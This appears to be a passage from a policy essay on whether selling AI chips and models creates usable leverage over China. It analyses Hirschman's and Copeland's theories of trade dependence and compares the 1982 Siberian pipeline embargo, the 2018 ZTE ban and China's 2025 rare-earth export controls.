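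Every laboratory wants to save compute, so these inventions don't prove that the export controls made Chinese developers more creative. DeepSeek's code for coping with the H800's slow links is the clearest response to the controls, because Nvidia had slowed those links only to satisfy American rules. Latent attention would have been useful with any chip, though a company short of chips had more reason to look for it.

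Chinese developers have more often followed American companies in choosing what to build. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that a model could solve harder problems if it spent more time reasoning, but kept most of its method secret. DeepSeek imitated the product with R1, released four months later, but had to invent part of the method itself.

Access to Llama probably did more than exclusion to get Chinese developers started, because they learned from its design before OpenAI's 2024 block and soon improved on it. That counts against the hope that a rival with a free foreign model won't build its own. Exclusion later brought them customers and another reason to improve their models, but many still went to considerable trouble to keep using Claude.

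## Whether a seller can use the dependence it creates

In late 2026 Chinese laboratories still wanted Nvidia's chips for training, and some had made great efforts to keep using Claude. Apart from revenue, that dependence helps the United States only if it restrains Beijing or can be used to win concessions. Kissinger's "economic levers" and Sheehan's "leash" both assume that a government can use such dependence to influence another country's behavior.

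### Trade as a source of power

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman explained that a government gains power over a trading partner when it can threaten to stop trade and the partner would suffer more from the break. He called this the influence effect. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's, so a break would have hurt Bulgaria far more.

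Hirschman thought the seller's influence depended on how much the partner gained from the trade, how long and painful replacing it would be, and how hard the businesses that relied on it would lobby to keep it. In China those businesses include ByteDance and Alibaba, which could not get their government to let in most of the H200s they wanted.

Hirschman also described a supply effect, in which a country uses trade to build stockpiles and shifts its purchases to reliable partners. In *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, Eichengreen expects countries that suffer from the influence effect to respond this way. He thinks American export controls give China reason to speed up its investment in technology with military uses.

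Dale Copeland, a political scientist, argues that leaders act more on the trade they expect than on the trade they have now. He defends this argument against three critics in a debate, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016). In his example, trade raises a country's output from 100 to 110, but a later cut-off lowers it to 85 because the country has come to rely on foreign supplies and markets. Copeland measures the country's dependence as the full drop of 25. One critic, Patrick Shea, objected that the country could rebuild and return to 100. Copeland answered that its rivals would have grown in the meantime, an answer that applies well to AI laboratories.

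In Copeland's theory, a country that expects good trade has a reason to behave moderately, while one that expects to lose it may act before its position gets worse. One of his examples is Japan in 1941. After the United States cut off its oil, Japan tried three rounds of diplomacy and then went to war. A review from the Independent Institute applies the theory to détente, when the Soviet Union showed restraint after a 1972 trade deal but stopped doing so when the trade did not follow.

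Benjamin Fordham, another critic, pointed out that Copeland studied only crises, wars and the periods leading up to them. That leaves out quiet relationships in which trade may have kept the peace. Copeland's cases therefore can't show how often dependence restrains a country without anyone making a threat.

### Why threatened countries leave

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models this problem formally. Governments first choose their industrial and trade policies. A dominant country then tells foreign firms to meet its demands or lose its supplies. Its power over a firm is the difference between what the firm earns by accepting and by refusing, so the dominant country wants its own product to be good and every substitute to be poor.

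The other governments anticipate this, so they subsidise domestic alternatives and restrict the foreign product even when it is better, much as Beijing has done with the H200. In the simplest version of the model, which concerns financial services, every country cuts itself off completely, and all of them end up worse off than if nobody had made threats or prepared for them.

The dominant country can keep more power by limiting its use of threats than by staying free to make them, because other governments will stay in its network if they believe in the limit. This more careful version of the case for selling requires a promise that the buyer can trust, perhaps made through an international organisation.

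In the model, the seller's power also rises steeply as its share of supply approaches 100%. Clayton and colleagues stress that controlling 95% of an input is very different from controlling 85%. Suppose buyers shift their relative purchases by about 5% when one supplier's price rises by 1% relative to another's. Under the standard demand formula they use, losing a supplier with half the market then raises the effective cost of the input by 19%. Losing one with 85% raises it by 61%, and losing one with 95% raises it by 111%. A buyer can therefore escape much of the threat by developing a fairly small alternative.

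Whether a threat is worth making depends on how long the buyer would take to build a substitute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a buyer's dependence is worth 10 units a year to the seller and would otherwise last 20 years. If a threat prompts the buyer to build a substitute in three years, the seller loses 170 units. If the substitute takes twelve years, the seller loses only 80. When substitution is slow, the threat frightens the buyer more and the seller loses less by making it.

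### The Siberian pipeline, 1982

When Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan blamed Moscow and banned sales of American oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The ban affected a planned pipeline, about 4,650 kilometres long, that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. The European companies that had sold Moscow the 25-megawatt turbines for the pipeline's compressor stations relied on General Electric (GE) for the rotors.

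It was never clear what Moscow would have to do to get the rotors back. Officially the ban was a response to events in Poland, but the administration had been trying to talk Europe out of the pipeline since the previous spring. *Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt and Gold, 1982) describes a group around Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger that wanted to stop the pipeline altogether, because it feared that Moscow would spend the income on Western technology and could threaten to cut off Europe's gas. West European governments replied that they could protect themselves with other supplies, such as Dutch and Norwegian gas.

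In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign firms that made equipment under American licences. The main target was Alsthom-Atlantique, a French company that already had GE's drawings and could make the rotors without help. The CIA judged in *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* (1982) that most of the European companies would probably have obeyed if their governments had not intervened. But the French and British governments ordered their companies to deliver. John Brown, a British turbine maker, faced a loss of about $250 million if it broke its Soviet contract and possible bankruptcy if Washington cut off its GE parts. Washington had threatened firms whose governments could overrule it. A later paper by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger studies whether a dominant country should threaten foreign firms or their governments.

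Moscow also had time to adapt. The CIA noted that the Soviet Union could begin deliveries in 1984 through existing pipelines, which had at least 6 billion cubic metres of spare capacity a year. The agency expected the sanctions to delay the new line by about a year, while the administration said up to two.

The Soviet government meanwhile ordered a crash programme to build large turbines at home. At the end of June, the *Washington Post*'s *Soviets Said to Dash West's Hope for Massive Deal* reported that European companies would lose expected orders for five more pipelines as a result. According to the CIA's *USSR* (1984), Soviet factories, with help from the aviation ministry, increased their annual turbine output from about 1,000 megawatts in 1981 to 2,100 in 1983. The increase equalled the power of 44 large turbines a year, compared with the 120 that Moscow had ordered from the West.

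The embargo made the Soviet Union more self-reliant, but the turbines it built were unreliable. The CIA's *USSR* (1988) reported that although the programme had met its goals for quantity, the turbines had become so unreliable that they threatened winter gas supplies to the country's industrial west.

On 12 November 1982, Reagan wrote to the British prime minister about the change of policy (*Reagan letter to Thatcher*), and he lifted the ban the next day. Poland was still under martial law. The allies had agreed to study their trade with the Soviet bloc and to tighten some controls, though France denied being a party to the agreement. The Soviet government had conceded nothing, and it received its European turbines while continuing to build its own.

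### ZTE, 2018

Washington's threat against ZTE, the Chinese telecoms company, worked much faster. In 2017 ZTE admitted illegally shipping American equipment to Iran. It paid $892 million and promised to punish the employees responsible. The Commerce Department suspended a seven-year ban on American supplies on condition that ZTE kept its word. The department then found that ZTE had paid many of those employees their full bonuses and lied about it, and imposed the ban in April 2018.

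American companies supplied an estimated quarter or more of ZTE's components, including chips for its phones and networks. On 9 May, a little over three weeks later, ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. President Trump soon said he was working with Xi Jinping to get the company back into business, because too many Chinese jobs had been lost.

In the June settlement ZTE paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow against future violations, replaced its board and accepted American-chosen compliance monitors for ten years. Washington lifted the ban in July. The company made these large concessions to save itself, but Beijing did not have to change any policy.

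ZTE lost about 7 billion yuan in 2018 and was profitable again in 2019. It kept buying American chips, but it also roughly doubled its annual research spending between 2018 and 2022, to about 22 billion yuan. Securing its supplies by obeying American rules cost less than replacing every part.

The Chinese government drew a broader lesson from the ban about depending on foreign technology. In May 2018 Xi told the country's leading scientists that China could not obtain core technologies by asking, buying or begging. That summer the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* ran a series on 35 technologies for which China depended on foreigners. The drive for self-reliance predated the ban, but the ban gave it an example that Chinese executives understood.

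Washington might have limited the damage by presenting the ban as ordinary law enforcement, so that other Chinese companies could expect to keep their supplies if they obeyed the same rules. Trump made that harder to believe when he eased the punishment as a favour to Xi during trade talks, which implied that a later president could also impose such a penalty for political reasons.

### Rare earths, 2025

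In April 2025 China used the same kind of power against the United States. Two days after Trump announced steep new tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Carmakers ran short within weeks, and in May Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week because it lacked magnets.

The threat worked quickly because a car needs only a few magnets but can't run without them. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a rise in the price of such an input barely changes the cost of the final product, so the danger is losing the input altogether. If the magnets in a $40,000 car cost $100, tripling their price adds 0.5% to the cost of the car, but the factory can't finish the car without them.

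The two governments cut their tariffs in mid-May, but China was slow to issue licences. Washington retaliated by restricting sales of chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane. After talks in London in June, China promised to speed up licences and the United States lifted those restrictions. In July Washington also let Nvidia resume H20 sales, which Lutnick described as part of the deal on magnets.

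In October Beijing extended its controls to more elements and claimed authority over some goods made abroad with even tiny amounts of Chinese material, as the American foreign-direct product rule does for American technology. Three weeks later Trump and Xi agreed to a truce. China suspended its October rules for a year but kept its April licence requirement, and Washington suspended its extension of the Entity List to listed firms' subsidiaries.

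Bresnick says the controls "spooked" Washington into a softer technology policy, and he worries that Washington gave up a long-term advantage for short-term calm. He is probably right about the ownership rule, which Washington suspended as part of an explicit exchange. The H20 decision is less clear, because Jensen Huang had been lobbying for it and some officials thought the sales were good policy anyway. Patterson and Mallaby say in *Trump-Xi + Mutually Assured Disruption + Boeing, Beef, and Beans* that critical minerals and chip controls were still at issue when Trump visited Beijing in 2026.

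The United States and its allies also began spending money to reduce their dependence. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which owns the main American rare-earth mine. It also guaranteed the company a price of $110 a kilogram, nearly twice the market price at the time, for its most important product for ten years. In October the United States and Australia each promised at least $1 billion for mineral projects within six months. The European Union announced a €3 billion programme in December, and in February 2026 Washington announced a mineral stockpile worth about $12 billion, mostly financed by a government loan.

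A seller can lift its embargo and let cheap exports destroy the alternatives that the embargo encouraged. After the 2010 restrictions, investors put money into the same American mine, but prices fell once Chinese supplies returned, and the mine's owner went bankrupt in 2015. The price guarantee prevents a repeat of this at the taxpayer's expense.

Even so, replacing China will be slow. MP planned to open its large new magnet factory in 2028 and to reach a total capacity of 10,000 tonnes a year, while China makes well over 200,000. Akimitsu is somewhat optimistic because rare-earth deposits are much less concentrated than processing plants, and governments can pay to build plants elsewhere. If Clayton and colleagues are right about how a supplier's power falls as alternatives appear, the first 10% of supply from outside China would do more for American security than any later 10%.

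### Speed, alternatives and staying power

| | Siberian pipeline, 1982 | ZTE, 2018 | Rare earths, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before the threat hurt | A year or more | About three weeks | About six weeks |
| Other suppliers | A French licensee and Soviet factories | Few for its most important chips | Almost none for several elements |
| What the seller won | Nothing from Moscow | Fines, new managers and monitors | Suspension of at least one American control |
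| Time to find a substitute | About two years for quantity, longer for quality | Still buying American chips years later | Probably many years |

The pipeline ban failed in nearly every respect. Moscow could wait it out, while Washington was punishing its own allies. In the other two cases, the target was in trouble before the seller had suffered much harm. Speed matters because governments rarely keep up a threat for long when it also harms their own side. Reagan gave up after less than eleven months, and Trump relented on ZTE after three.

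The demands also differed in how hard they were to meet. ZTE could meet Washington's terms by paying money and dismissing people. China asked Washington to drop rules that Washington could suspend with a signature. Moscow would have had to change its policy towards Poland, which mattered more to it than a pipeline.

All three targets tried to reduce their exposure, but only the Soviet Union had a rough substitute within a couple of years. So a seller can use its leverage and still keep much of it if the product is hard enough to replace. China was able to threaten again in October 2025, six months after its first restrictions. These cases are a biased sample, because when a buyer quietly avoids offending its supplier, there is no crisis to study.

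### Whether AI chips give the same hold

AI chips are more like the pipeline's turbines than like magnets. A car factory needs new magnets for every car it makes, but a data centre can keep running the chips it already has. Suppose China has 100 units of compute and is adding 50 a year, 30 of them imported. If Washington stops the imports for six months, China ends up with 110 units instead of 125, or 12% less. That would set back its leading laboratories, but no service would have to close.

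A cut-off would set China back further the longer it lasted. Marciniak (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that AI chips lose value quickly as better ones replace them. A three-year cut-off would hurt China badly. But Nvidia would lose sales from the first day and would lobby to end the ban, while Beijing could ration its chips and wait.

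Chips are a large part of the cost of an AI data centre, so a buyer who has to use worse ones pays much more for the same computing, but can still get it if it can find enough chips. Except in training the largest models, losing Nvidia's chips is therefore expensive for China, but not crippling in the way that losing magnets was for carmakers.

Some other products would give Washington more leverage than finished chips, because it could threaten to cut buyers off faster. Chip-design software needs regular licences and updates, and a provider can stop rented compute at once. Lithography machines depend on outside servicing, but Washington would need the Dutch government's help to stop it, and allies refused to cooperate in 1982 over the Soviet gas pipeline.

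The United States also has little chance of repeating the ZTE settlement with chips. A company might accept monitors and fines to keep its supplies, but American officials would want concessions from Beijing on issues such as Taiwan or military AI. Those concessions resemble the demand over Poland, and China would probably endure a long shortage before making them. Washington could more plausibly trade chips for something limited, such as steady exports of rare earths.

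Washington does not need to have been selling chips to offer them in return for a concession. In 2025, Chinese officials asked for high-bandwidth memory, which Washington was already withholding. An offer to supply a denied technology is valuable because the buyer has no good substitute. But the seller loses most of its bargaining power once the buyer has stockpiled what it needs, and Beijing would have to trust that the supplies would last long enough to be worth a concession.
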